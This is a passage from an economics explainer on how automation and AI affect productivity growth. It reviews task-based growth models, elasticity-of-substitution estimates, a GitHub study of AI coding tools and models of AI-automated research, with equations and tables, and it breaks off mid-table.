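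American productivity followed a similar course. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) describes a single burst of growth since the slowdown of the 1970s. Output per hour rose roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and then growth slowed.

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the combined effects of producing and using software and research on software supplied half of the growth in output per hour in 2017–24, or about 1.0 of 2.0 percentage points a year. It also attributes half of the 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–17 to software. That implies a contribution of about 0.4 points a year in the earlier period, when output per hour grew 0.8 percent a year.

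The recent contribution is more than twice the 0.38 points that steam engines and railways added at their peak in 1850–70. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the software industry. Software production already makes up about 4 percent of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engines reached only in the 1860s, about a century after their introduction.

Bontadini and colleagues' result is better read as an estimate for machine cognition in general, because most of the software that firms bought between 2017 and 2022 had little to do with language models. They go too far in presenting it as a sign that AI is already raising productivity. Even under the broader reading, some of the measured gain came from the programmers whose thinking is built into the software. Frey is skeptical of an AI boom because output per hour rose just 0.2 percent over the year to the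 end of 2025, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. However, a single year of productivity data is too noisy to settle the question.

A contribution of one percentage point a year is large for any technology, but tiny compared with a trillionfold fall in the cost of computing. Jones attributes the gap to the work that computers still leave to people. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

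### A falling share of income

If computing power and the rest of the economy were good substitutes, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on computers as prices fell. Jones and Tonetti show that this happened only briefly. Information technology's share of private business income was about 3.7 percent before the internet boom of the late 1990s and 4.3 percent at the boom's height, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

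For an input with a small share, the relation between price and share is approximately

$$\frac{s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}} \approx \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

where p is the input's price relative to the price of output. Because the share fell along with the price, Jones and Tonetti conclude that σ is below 1, so that computing and other inputs are complements.

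The size of the decline is harder to reconcile with their σ of 0.3. If the price of computing fell 17 percent a year, toward the slow end of the estimates Nordhaus cites, it would drop about a hundredfold in 25 years. With σ at 0.3, the share would then have fallen from 4.3 percent to less than 0.2 percent. The actual fall, to 3.0 percent, implies a σ of about 0.92.

Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference. In it, σ describes how easily one task replaces another while computers do a fixed set of tasks. But computers also took over new tasks, such as selling books and giving directions, and each added to the income from computers. If this explanation is right, nearly all of the 3.0 percent comes from work that computers didn't do in 2000. Alternatively, σ may be close to 1. We can't tell from the income share which is right, because it combines the effect of cheaper computing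 with the effect of new uses for it.

Part of the decline may also come from how computing is defined. Bontadini and colleagues put software capital, including the research behind it, at about 6 percent of the American nonfarm business economy, so the 3.0 percent probably leaves out a good deal of software. If firms shifted their spending from hardware to software, computing as a whole may have declined less than it appears to have.

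The share could now be rising again. According to Epoch AI, investment in data centers, AI hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier level. If the new equipment earns a normal return, its owners will receive a growing part of national income.

Official statistics may be slow to show the change. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, pays other companies to manufacture them. In August 2026 Epoch AI traced this supply chain and concluded that the statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. It estimates that this omission lowers measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Missing output also lowers measured TFP growth, unless the statistics also miss the inputs that produced it. The missing output has little direct effect on the 3.0 percent share, which measures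 the income computers generate for the firms that use them and excludes what Nvidia earns from designing chips.

### Tasks for people and tasks for machines

Computers are only one kind of machine. To measure automation as a whole, Jones and Tonetti divide production into tasks, each of which firms can do with machines or with people:

$$Y_i = a_i K_i + b_i L_i$$

Y_i is the amount of task i done, K_i and L_i are the capital and labor firms use for it, and a_i and b_i measure how much a unit of each can do. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes. A CES function combines the tasks into output, with σ at 0.3, so the tasks are strong complements. A cash register can take over a cashier's sums, but it can't make up for empty shelves. A term Z multiplies the combined output, covering improvements such as higher product quality and falling if resources end up in the wrong firms.

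The value of 0.3 comes from research on how easily capital and labor substitute for each other. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that found an average estimate of 0.3, and two recent studies that found 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ because firms hand some tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

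A firm gives a task to machines when they become the cheaper way to do it:

$$\frac{a_i}{r} \geq \frac{b_i}{w}$$

where r is the cost of using a unit of capital and w is the wage. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time, so that each invoice costs $2. A machine can do the job for $3, but its cost falls 10 percent a year. After about four years the machine is as cheap as the clerk, and the firm switches. It saves almost nothing on the day it does so. Ten years later, processing an invoice costs 70 cents, and the firm saves $1.30 compared with the clerk's old cost. The entire saving comes from improvements made after the switch.

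This is why Jones and Tonetti find that automating a marginal task adds nothing to TFP at the moment of the switch. The result holds only if machines improve smoothly. If someone suddenly offers a machine that processes invoices for $1, the firm saves half its costs at once. Smooth improvement is a reasonable approximation for thousands of tasks over seven decades, but less so for language models, which learned to write useful code within a few years.

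### The growth equation

If the switch adds nothing, TFP can grow in only a few ways. Machines can get better at the tasks they already do, people can get better at theirs, or Z can rise. Let m be the average yearly improvement of machines and h that of people. By Hulten's theorem, each improvement counts in proportion to the cost of the tasks it affects:

$$g_A = g_Z + s_K m + s_L h$$

The shares of capital and labor add up to 1, so we can replace s_L with 1 − s_K and collect the terms:

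$$g_A = (g_Z + h) + s_K (m - h)$$

The first bracket is the baseline growth that would occur if machines improved no faster than people. The second term is the extra growth from giving part of the work to machines that improve faster. It depends on the size of that part, measured by capital's share of income, and on how much faster machines improve than people.

Nobody records m or h, so Jones and Tonetti infer them from output per hour. After an adjustment for changes in labor's share of income, it grew 2.3 percent a year in the private business sector from 1950 to 2023. Some of that growth came from automation, because workers who no longer do one task can concentrate on the others. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth of output per hour. Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7 percent, which gives

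$$g_Z + h \leq 2.3 - \frac{1.7}{1-0.3} \approx -0.1$$

The baseline is therefore at most −0.1 percent a year. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year, and capital's share averaged 0.35. To make up the difference, machines must have improved faster than people by at least (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or about 3.7 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti get 3.6 from the unrounded data.

These are limits because the tasks firms automate may not be typical. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor as the average human task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. If these tasks used more labor than average, automation explains even more of the growth in output per hour, and the baseline is lower still.

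The finding that people hardly improved in 73 years excludes the gains from many more of them going to college, because the official TFP figures already subtract the effect of schooling. Jones and Tonetti suspect that today's graduates are not much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950. At first, little changes. Machines still account for about 35 percent of income, and their improvement still raises TFP by more than 1 percent a year.

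But as those tasks get cheaper, they make up a shrinking share of total cost. In the real economy, capital's share rose to 42 percent by 2023 because machines kept taking over new work. In the frozen economy, it falls almost to zero, and further improvements to the machines have hardly any effect. Growth then depends on people, who aren't getting more productive. The frozen economy loses at least 1.0 of the 1.2 points of yearly TFP growth, or 87 percent. Over the whole period, TFP would have risen by about 12 percent instead of about 140 percent.

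The table gives the same estimates for several industries, in percent a year except for the last column. Jones and Tonetti held automation at its 1950 level for private business and farming, and at its 1987 level for the others, whose data end in 2017.

| Sector | TFP growth | Baseline, at most | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
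| Farming | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 12.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 50% |

The industries lose less than the economy as a whole mainly because the loss had only 30 years to build up in most of them. Farming had just as long as private business, but capital earned a much larger share of farming's income, so that share had further to fall.

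The row for computers covers their manufacture, not their use in offices. TFP in computer manufacturing grew 12.8 percent a year, and the baseline could account for up to 9.0 points of that. A better chip design raises the value of a factory's output whether people or robots do the assembly. So computers, which automated so much other work, may have improved mainly because engineers had better ideas, and less because their own production was automated.

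How much growth automation explains also depends on whether a machine's later improvements count. Automation explains no growth at the moment a machine takes over a task, but it explains most of TFP growth if every later improvement in the machine is included. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. Google added little in its first year, but a great deal if everything it has done since counts as an effect of its founding. In *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, Balsinde puts the share of growth due to automation at "around half".

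The frozen economy isn't a realistic history either, because it assumes that inventors would have improved machines and people's tools at the same rates as before. If machines could not have taken over new tasks, more inventors would probably have worked on tools that help people, so the real loss from freezing automation would have been smaller. But firms with fewer uses for machines would also have bought fewer of them, and the loss from that lower investment would come on top of the loss in TFP.

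### Where the automation rate comes from

Everything in the calculation except x and σ comes from official statistics. No agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used estimates from ChatGPT. For each sector, ChatGPT listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task by each decade. Jones and Tonetti averaged these estimates with equal weight on each task. For private business, the automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

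The results for private business change as follows under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Baseline, at most | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1 | 0.1 | – |

Halving the automation rate removes almost the entire result. Machines would then need to have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people. Even if capital's share had fallen from 42 percent to zero, that lead would account for just 0.04 points of TFP growth. The true lead could be larger, since 0.1 is a lower limit, but the data would no longer be evidence that automation mattered much.

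Halving the rate is not an extreme test. If machines did a third of all tasks in 1950 and took over the rest half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, they would have done about 64 percent of them in 2023 instead of 81 percent. It is hard to see how a list of tasks could rule out 64 percent. A model that divides office work into twenty tasks and factory work into eighty will get a different average from one that does the opposite. The published instructions were also still rough, and those for the motor industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task.

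The assumption about which tasks machines take over matters just as much. The calculation multiplies x by the labor used in the newly automated tasks, relative to the average task. If those tasks used half as much labor as the average, the effect would be the same as halving x.

The list also excludes new kinds of work, such as repairing computers, because every task on it has to date from 1950 or earlier. If people now spend much of their time on tasks that didn't exist then, machines do less than 81 percent of today's work. Jones and Tonetti reply that most new tasks are new ways of doing old ones. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. This argument works well for farming but is less convincing for an economy in which many people do jobs, such as running a website, that have no obvious counterpart in 1950.

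In the row for σ = 0.5, a loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have fallen without further automation, because people and everything else in the baseline got worse by at least 0.9 percent a year. That is implausible over seven decades, which suggests that ChatGPT's automation rate is too high if σ is 0.5. Even the main estimate, a baseline of −0.1 percent, leaves no net growth from better management or from workers learning on the job, which Erdil and Barnett consider major sources of TFP growth. In Jones's earlier accounting, better use of talent alone added 0.3 points a year. For the baseline to be negative, something else must have offset these gains. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the allocation of resources across the economy may have worsened.

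Without relying on ChatGPT, Jones and Tonetti calculate that the productivity of capital as a whole fell 1.0 percent a year in private business, even though individual machines improved. They explain the decline by arguing that firms spread their capital over more and more tasks, which left less for each. But when income shares are fairly stable, this figure mostly reflects capital growing faster than output. Firms could have accumulated capital that quickly without automating anything, so the finding is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it.

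Jones and Tonetti were open about these problems in their January 2026 draft, where they called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. In that draft, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector, and freezing automation in 1950 eliminated essentially all TFP growth. In the March draft, the source of the figures given here, the minimum lead was about 3 points and freezing automation eliminated 87 percent of TFP growth. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) as a working paper in November. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because machines plainly took over a great deal of work after 1950 and it would be surprising if TFP had grown as fast without that.

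### Ideas and energy inside the machines

Jones and Tonetti count both a combine harvester and a payroll program as automation, although only the payroll program does cognitive work. The 87 percent therefore wouldn't measure the contribution of machine cognition even if it were exact. Liu and colleagues found that new technology before 1980 was mostly related to manual tasks, so much of the automation since 1950 probably replaced physical labor.

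Other sources also contribute to the improvement of machines, m. Engineers and scientists designed the better machines, so the same growth that Jones and Tonetti credit to automation appears under research in Jones's earlier accounting. Adding the two contributions would count that growth twice.

Part of the measured improvement in machines also comes from a larger supply of energy, because Jones and Tonetti measure output as value added. If a factory replaces a lathe with one that has a stronger motor and cuts twice as fast, it may use twice as much electricity, but the accounts show only a more productive machine.

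But where statistical agencies adjust machine prices for quality, improvements in quality are counted in K instead of m. The 3.6-point lead therefore leaves out part of the progress in computing, where these adjustments are largest.

Stern and Kander's simulation held Sweden's energy supply fixed, much as Jones and Tonetti held automation fixed. Holding American electricity supply at its 1950 level might also eliminate most TFP growth, since firms could not have powered most of the machines that replaced workers. Much of the lost growth would be the same growth that Jones and Tonetti attribute to automation.

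## How much would output rise if thinking were free and nothing else changed?

If machines did all cognitive labor at no cost, but the economy kept its present equipment, energy and physical workers, output would probably rise by 10 to 130 percent. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and everything else. The gain would be many times larger if thinking could easily replace physical work, as Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI believes it can.

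### A formula for free thinking

Jones and Tonetti derive the gain from the CES function. Let C be the output of cognitive tasks and P the output of all other tasks:

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = a\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

In competitive markets, each term on the right divided by the left side equals that group's share of income. If cognitive tasks earn a share s, the other tasks earn

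$$1-s = (1-a)\left(\frac{P}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Now let C grow without limit while P stays the same. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the C term shrinks to zero. Only the P term is left, so the new output, Y*, satisfies

$$\left(\frac{Y^*}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = 1-s \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{Y^*}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

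The formula no longer contains the weight a, which nobody can observe, so we need only the income share and σ. The table applies the formula to several of the earlier estimates of cognitive labor's share of GDP.

| Share of GDP going to cognitive labor | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 times | 1.25 times | 1.40 times | 1.95 times | no limit |
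| 28% | 1.15 times | 1.39 times | 1.64 times | 2.68 times | no limit |
| 33% | 1.19 times | 1.50 times | 1.84 times | 3.38 times | no limit |
| 42% | 1.26 times | 1.72 times | 2.26 times | 5.13 times | no limit |

With Jones and Tonetti's share of one third and their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited thinking would add only 19 percent to output. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of their forecasts, discusses their model with σ at 0.2, which would lower the gain to 11 percent. The share matters less than σ. Doubling the share from 20 to 40 percent, with σ at 0.3, would raise the gain from 10 to about 24 percent. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75, with the share at one third, would raise it from 19 to 238 percent.

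For small shares, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. If machines did 95 percent of all work for free, including physical work, output would rise 20-fold at σ = 0.5 but only 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. The remaining 5 percent might include rewiring an old building or looking after a dementia patient through the night.

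Machine cognition needs chips and electricity, so it will never be entirely free, and ignoring their cost raises the formula's estimate of the gain. The formula also holds P fixed, which assumes that the people who used to do the thinking don't take up other work. If some of them became electricians or nurses, output would rise further.

### Why more intelligence eventually stops helping

Kording and Marinescu start from robotics and neuroscience instead of growth accounting. An effector is anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence determines how well people or machines use an effector. A better-planned dig wastes less fuel and fewer trips, but once the shovel moves as much earth as it physically can, further planning achieves nothing.

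Their model has two sectors, each with its own labor and capital. The physical sector combines workers with machines and buildings to produce P. The intelligence sector combines workers with AI capital to produce I, and there the two replace each other easily. A third equation combines the sectors:

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

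The weight τ governs the importance of the physical sector. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the I term vanishes as I grows and output approaches a ceiling of

$$Y_{\max} = \tau^{1/\rho} P$$

This is the same result as Jones and Tonetti's, written in terms of the weight instead of the income share. It doesn't depend on how easily one kind of thinking replaces another, because machines do all of it.

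Kording and Marinescu also allow for diminishing returns inside the intelligence sector, so that doubling AI capital less than doubles I. On its own, this would only slow growth, because increasing AI capital without limit would still increase I without limit. The ceiling comes entirely from the complementarity between intelligence and physical work.

Output also approaches the ceiling quickly. With their main σ of 0.6 and a one-third share for thinking, doubling the amount of thinking raises output 22 percent, a tenfold increase raises it 58 percent, a hundredfold increase 77 percent, and an unlimited supply 84 percent. If the supply doubled every six months, as AI capital does in one of their simulations, it would grow tenfold in about 20 months. By then the economy would have more than two thirds of the possible gain from thinking alone.

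The ceiling on output can still be high. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, unlimited AI would raise output to about 18 times its level before any automation (calculated here from their published parameters). Free intelligence multiplies output by 8, because the intelligence sector starts with about three quarters of all income. Moving every worker into the physical sector multiplies it by another 2.3. But Kording and Marinescu chose the weight behind that income share to illustrate a particular path for wages, so the 18-fold figure isn't a forecast.

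Nobody has directly estimated how easily thinking replaces physical work, so they took their σ from the figure for capital and labor in American manufacturing, because capital resembles a physical input and labor an intelligent one. The match is loose, since factory workers lift and fasten things as well as think.

The other evidence offered for diminishing returns to intelligence is mostly indirect. For example, cognitive ability is slightly lower among the very highest earners than among those just below them, and Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time. The first finding concerns differences between individuals, from which we can infer little about an economy where everybody has more thinking available. The second concerns chatbots that are now several generations old.

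In the model, workers might lose even as output rises. As machines take over cognitive tasks, people move into physical work and share a fixed stock of equipment. In the baseline, wages first rise, because automated thinking makes physical workers more productive, and then fall as automation nears completion. A higher σ makes output rise more but leaves wages lower at the end. Doubling the stock of physical capital makes wages rise further before they fall.

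### Barnett's doubling

Barnett uses the same kind of equation but gets much larger numbers. His inputs are remote workers, R, and non-remote workers, N, and he gives remote work an initial weight of 34 percent, the share of job tasks that he found people can do remotely. He multiplies R by 100 to 1,000, an increase he thinks would require tens of billions of digital workers running in data centers. He also assumes that about half of the people displaced by these digital workers move to non-remote jobs.

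In his pessimistic case, σ is 0.5 and American GDP roughly doubles. We can reconstruct that result in two steps:

1. Practically free remote work multiplies output by 1/(1 − 0.34), or about 1.5.
2. Half of the displaced workers make up 17 percent of the workforce. Adding them to the 66 percent already in non-remote jobs gives 83 percent, an increase of 1.26 times. Since non-remote work is now the only limit on output, output rises by the same factor.

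Multiplying the two gives 1.9. It makes almost no difference whether remote work has grown 100-fold or 1,000-fold.

The second step works only because the equation leaves out capital. A quarter more builders and drivers produce a quarter more output without any additional tools or trucks. Suppose instead that remote tasks earn about 20 percent of GDP, the earlier estimate, and that capital earns about half of the rest. Free remote work now multiplies output by 1.26 instead of 1.5. If physical labor and capital combine in Cobb–Douglas form, adding 26 percent more workers to the same capital raises physical output by only 12 percent. Total output is multiplied by 1.26 × 1.12, so it rises about 40 percent instead of doubling.

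### Barnett's tenfold gain

In Barnett's optimistic case σ is 10, and GDP grows more than tenfold. His equation gives about 31-fold growth if remote work increases 100-fold, and about 300-fold if it increases 1,000-fold. Digital workers would do most of what the economy needs, and the supply of physical work would hardly matter. If a tenfold expansion took a decade, growth would exceed 25 percent a year. He considers a gain of this size probable, and a σ below 1 unrealistically conservative.

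His main evidence is the pandemic. In early 2020, roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. He argues that if remote and in-person work were complements, such a sudden shift between them should have reduced GDP much more. He fitted his equation to American data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, though he warns readers to take the exact figure with a "huge grain of salt".

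The data record where people worked, but the model depends on what kind of work they did. When a lawyer drafts a contract at home instead of in her office, the data show one more remote worker and one fewer non-remote worker. Output hardly changes, so the equation treats the two kinds of work as nearly interchangeable. But she is doing the same task as before, so her move doesn't show that remote work can replace work like driving a bus. The jobs that moved home were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about the jobs that couldn't. Government income support also held up spending, and official GDP may have missed a drop in quality when, for instance, doctors saw patients by video.

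Barnett acknowledges that output may have held up because a large share of work could be done remotely all along, and not because σ is high. He thinks this makes no difference to his conclusion, since a large remote share also means a large gain from automation. Kording and Marinescu, however, cite an estimate that 60 percent of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. With that share and σ at 0.5, Barnett's own method gives a gain of 2.5 × 1.75, or 4.4-fold. That would be enormous, but it is far below 31-fold or 300-fold, and including capital in the model would reduce it.

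His second piece of evidence is the σ of perhaps 4 between skilled and unskilled workers, who can replace each other in ways that software can't. But the exact value matters much less than whether σ is above 1 and stays there. At σ = 4, a hundredfold increase in remote work still raises output about 26-fold.

### Would a high elasticity last?

A published reply to Barnett argues that σ might not stay constant. A CES function assumes that it does, however much of each input the economy has. Economists use this function because it is convenient and because they normally study small changes, but the assumption isn't guaranteed to hold after one input has grown a thousandfold.

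The reply demonstrates this with an economy of two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Each needs some remote and some non-remote work, and neither can substitute one kind for the other, but customers switch very readily between the two products. When remote work gets cheaper, accounting gets cheaper relative to bricklaying, so customers buy more accounting and the whole economy uses more remote work. A statistician looking only at national totals would measure a high σ.

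But suppose accounting firms spend three quarters of their budgets on remote work and a quarter on people who have to be on site. Free remote work can then cut their costs by at most 75 percent. After that, cheaper software no longer makes accounting cheaper, customers have no further reason to switch, and the measured σ falls below 1. In one version of the example, σ starts at about 10 and remote work starts with a 34 percent share, as in Barnett's optimistic case, but output never exceeds about 2.3 times its initial level.

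The example is artificial, and a milder version of it still allows a 50-fold increase in output. It shows that a σ of 10 measured today is consistent with a final gain of 2.3-fold, 50-fold or 300-fold, though not that a bottleneck exists. That range removes most of the support for Barnett's optimistic case, even if we accept his reading of the pandemic.

The reply also questions whether 0.5 is a pessimistic value. Barnett took it from research on food and other goods, reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. But that research was about how consumers in poor countries respond to food prices. Studies of how firms combine inputs often find much lower values.

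### What happened when programmers got AI

Software development is the first large field in which machines have taken over much of the thinking. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub between 2022 and 2026. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This avoided comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI privately.

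The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work unsupervised brought it to 180 percent. The effect was smaller on measures of output closer to a finished product.

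| Measure of activity | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing the changes or preparing a release. The best-fitting σ is 0.25, even lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

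Their results for users were weaker still. The number of new releases rose in the Apple and Google app stores and among extensions for the Chrome browser. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. A growing proportion of the apps had almost no users. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

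This is the best direct evidence so far that weak links hold back machine cognition, but a σ of 0.25 between programming stages can't simply go into the formula for free thinking. The formula assumes that machines have taken over all thinking in every field, while the study measures what happens when they take over part of it in one field. The bottleneck was the thinking that people still did in reviewing code and deciding what to release, and better AI could remove it without robots.

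Some of the decline from one row of the table to the next may also come from the units. AI tools can write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines probably don't contain 17 times as much useful work. A 30 percent rise in releases is also consistent with more than one σ. If coding were free, the formula would give a 30 percent gain at σ = 0.25 if coding had made up about 54 percent of the cost of a release, or at σ = 0.5 if it had made up 23 percent. Demirer and colleagues could narrow down σ only by fitting all the stages together, so their estimate depends on the structure of their model. They couldn't observe software that companies write for their own use, and they caution that other fields may differ.

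Organizations also had little time to adjust. Energy users found far more substitutes over a decade than within a year, and software companies may likewise find ways to review less or automate testing, so a σ of 0.25 is more believable as a short-run figure than a permanent one.

### Relaxing the assumption that nothing else changes

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that people put more effort into removing bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, improving a task that holds back the whole economy becomes very profitable, as developing fuel-saving technology did after the oil shocks. Coey also objects to the assumption that either a machine or a person does each task. An electrician who gets instant advice from an AI system may finish a job in half the time, even though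 no machine can do the wiring. If making thinking free raises physical workers' productivity in this way, P rises and the formula understates the gain.

Bayesian Investor goes further and expects robots to do general physical labor about as well as people by around 2030. Output would then be limited by other things, such as energy, rather than by human work, and the σ that describes how much human work limits output would stop mattering. Even if that date is right, the argument doesn't conflict with a small gain from thinking alone, because it is about cheap robots as well as cheap thinking.

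The easiest assumption to relax is the fixed stock of physical capital. The following extension is the author's own, not Jones and Tonetti's. Suppose physical capital earns half of all non-cognitive income, as it would if thinking, physical labor and capital each earned a third of GDP. Suppose also that capital and physical labor combine in Cobb–Douglas form, so that physical output rises with the square root of capital. Let G be the gain from free thinking with capital fixed, and let y be output relative to its original level. If capital grows in proportion to output, then

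$$y = G\,y^{1/2} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad y = G^2$$

The extra output pays for more machines, as in the earlier calculation of induced capital, so output rises in total by the square of the original factor.

| σ, with thinking at a third of GDP | Capital fixed | Capital grows with output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.42 times |
| 0.5 | 1.50 times | 2.25 times |
| 0.6 | 1.84 times | 3.38 times |
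| 0.75 | 3.38 times | 11.4 times |

Firms might well invest more than this, because free thinking raises capital's share of income from a third to a half. At the same ratio of capital to output, each unit of capital then earns 1.5 times as much as before. If firms kept adding capital until the return fell back to its old level, that ratio would rise by half and every figure in the last column would be 1.5 times as large. At σ = 0.3, output would be 2.1 times its original level instead of 1.42 times.

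In the modest case, where σ = 0.3, making thinking free raises output 19 percent immediately. The rest of the gain comes only as the economy expands its stock of machines and buildings by 42 percent.

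## How much faster could ideas come if machines did the research?

If machines only took over the cognitive work that people do today, at no cost, output would rise once and then stop rising. Machine research could do more, because ideas stay in use and new ones can keep arriving. But economists' models give very different results. In one set of scenarios, faster research adds less than 1 percent to American labor productivity by 2030. In another model, growth becomes infinite within six years. The economist Anton Korinek co-wrote both studies. The results differ mainly because new ideas in the second model also improve the AI that does the research.

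### From a one-time gain to faster growth

A one-time increase in research effort speeds up growth only for a while, as the earlier example of doubling the number of researchers showed. If AI made research nine times as productive overnight and γ were one third, growth in ideas would jump from 1 percent a year to 9 percent but fall below 3 percent within ten years. The stock of ideas would end up about twice as large as it would otherwise.

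Research effort has to keep rising for growth to stay high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI could sustain that rise. As AI systems get better and faster at research, the effective research workforce grows. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce further. Because AI is software, a more efficient version also lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already owns.

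Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. If these do all the research, effort rises in proportion to S, and the idea production function becomes

$$g_S = c\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, so that γ is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. Suppose λ is 1 and software quality takes a year to double the first time. With γ at 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years. With γ at one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so four doublings take 15 years. Real software can't improve without limit, but the example shows how much depends on γ.

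According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, forecasters usually estimate γ by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, γ is above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

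However, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers. AI companies were also buying far more chips for experiments during those years. If the extra chips caused some of the progress, γ for thinking alone is lower and could be below 1.

Time is another limit. Eth and Davidson note that training a new AI system from scratch takes months and that testing an improvement often requires a lot of computing power. They think companies could find ways around both problems. Epoch AI points to limits on how much research can run in parallel. If ten experiments must be done in order because each depends on the previous result, a thousand extra researchers can't finish them a thousand times faster.

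### Bottlenecks inside research

Free thinking may also speed up research less than its advocates expect, because research has weak links of its own. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that a CES function combines into progress. (He is an economist at Northwestern University and a different person from Charles Jones.) A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks as efficiently as possible. If AI makes some of them free, progress speeds up by a factor of

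$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where s is the share of the budget that those tasks used to take, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

This gain is larger than the one from the earlier formula for free thinking, because the laboratory can spend the money it saves. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI makes a third of the budget unnecessary. If spending on the other tasks stayed the same, progress would be 1.5 times as fast. If the laboratory also spends the savings on those tasks, it can do 1.5 times as much of them, making progress 2.25 times as fast overall.

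Salaries make up about two thirds of US research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials make up the rest. The table applies the formula to several kinds of automation. The results of 1.44, 2.25 and 225 are Benjamin Jones's, and the others are calculated from his model.

| What becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of equipment and materials | 1.3 times | 1.44 times | 1.7 times |
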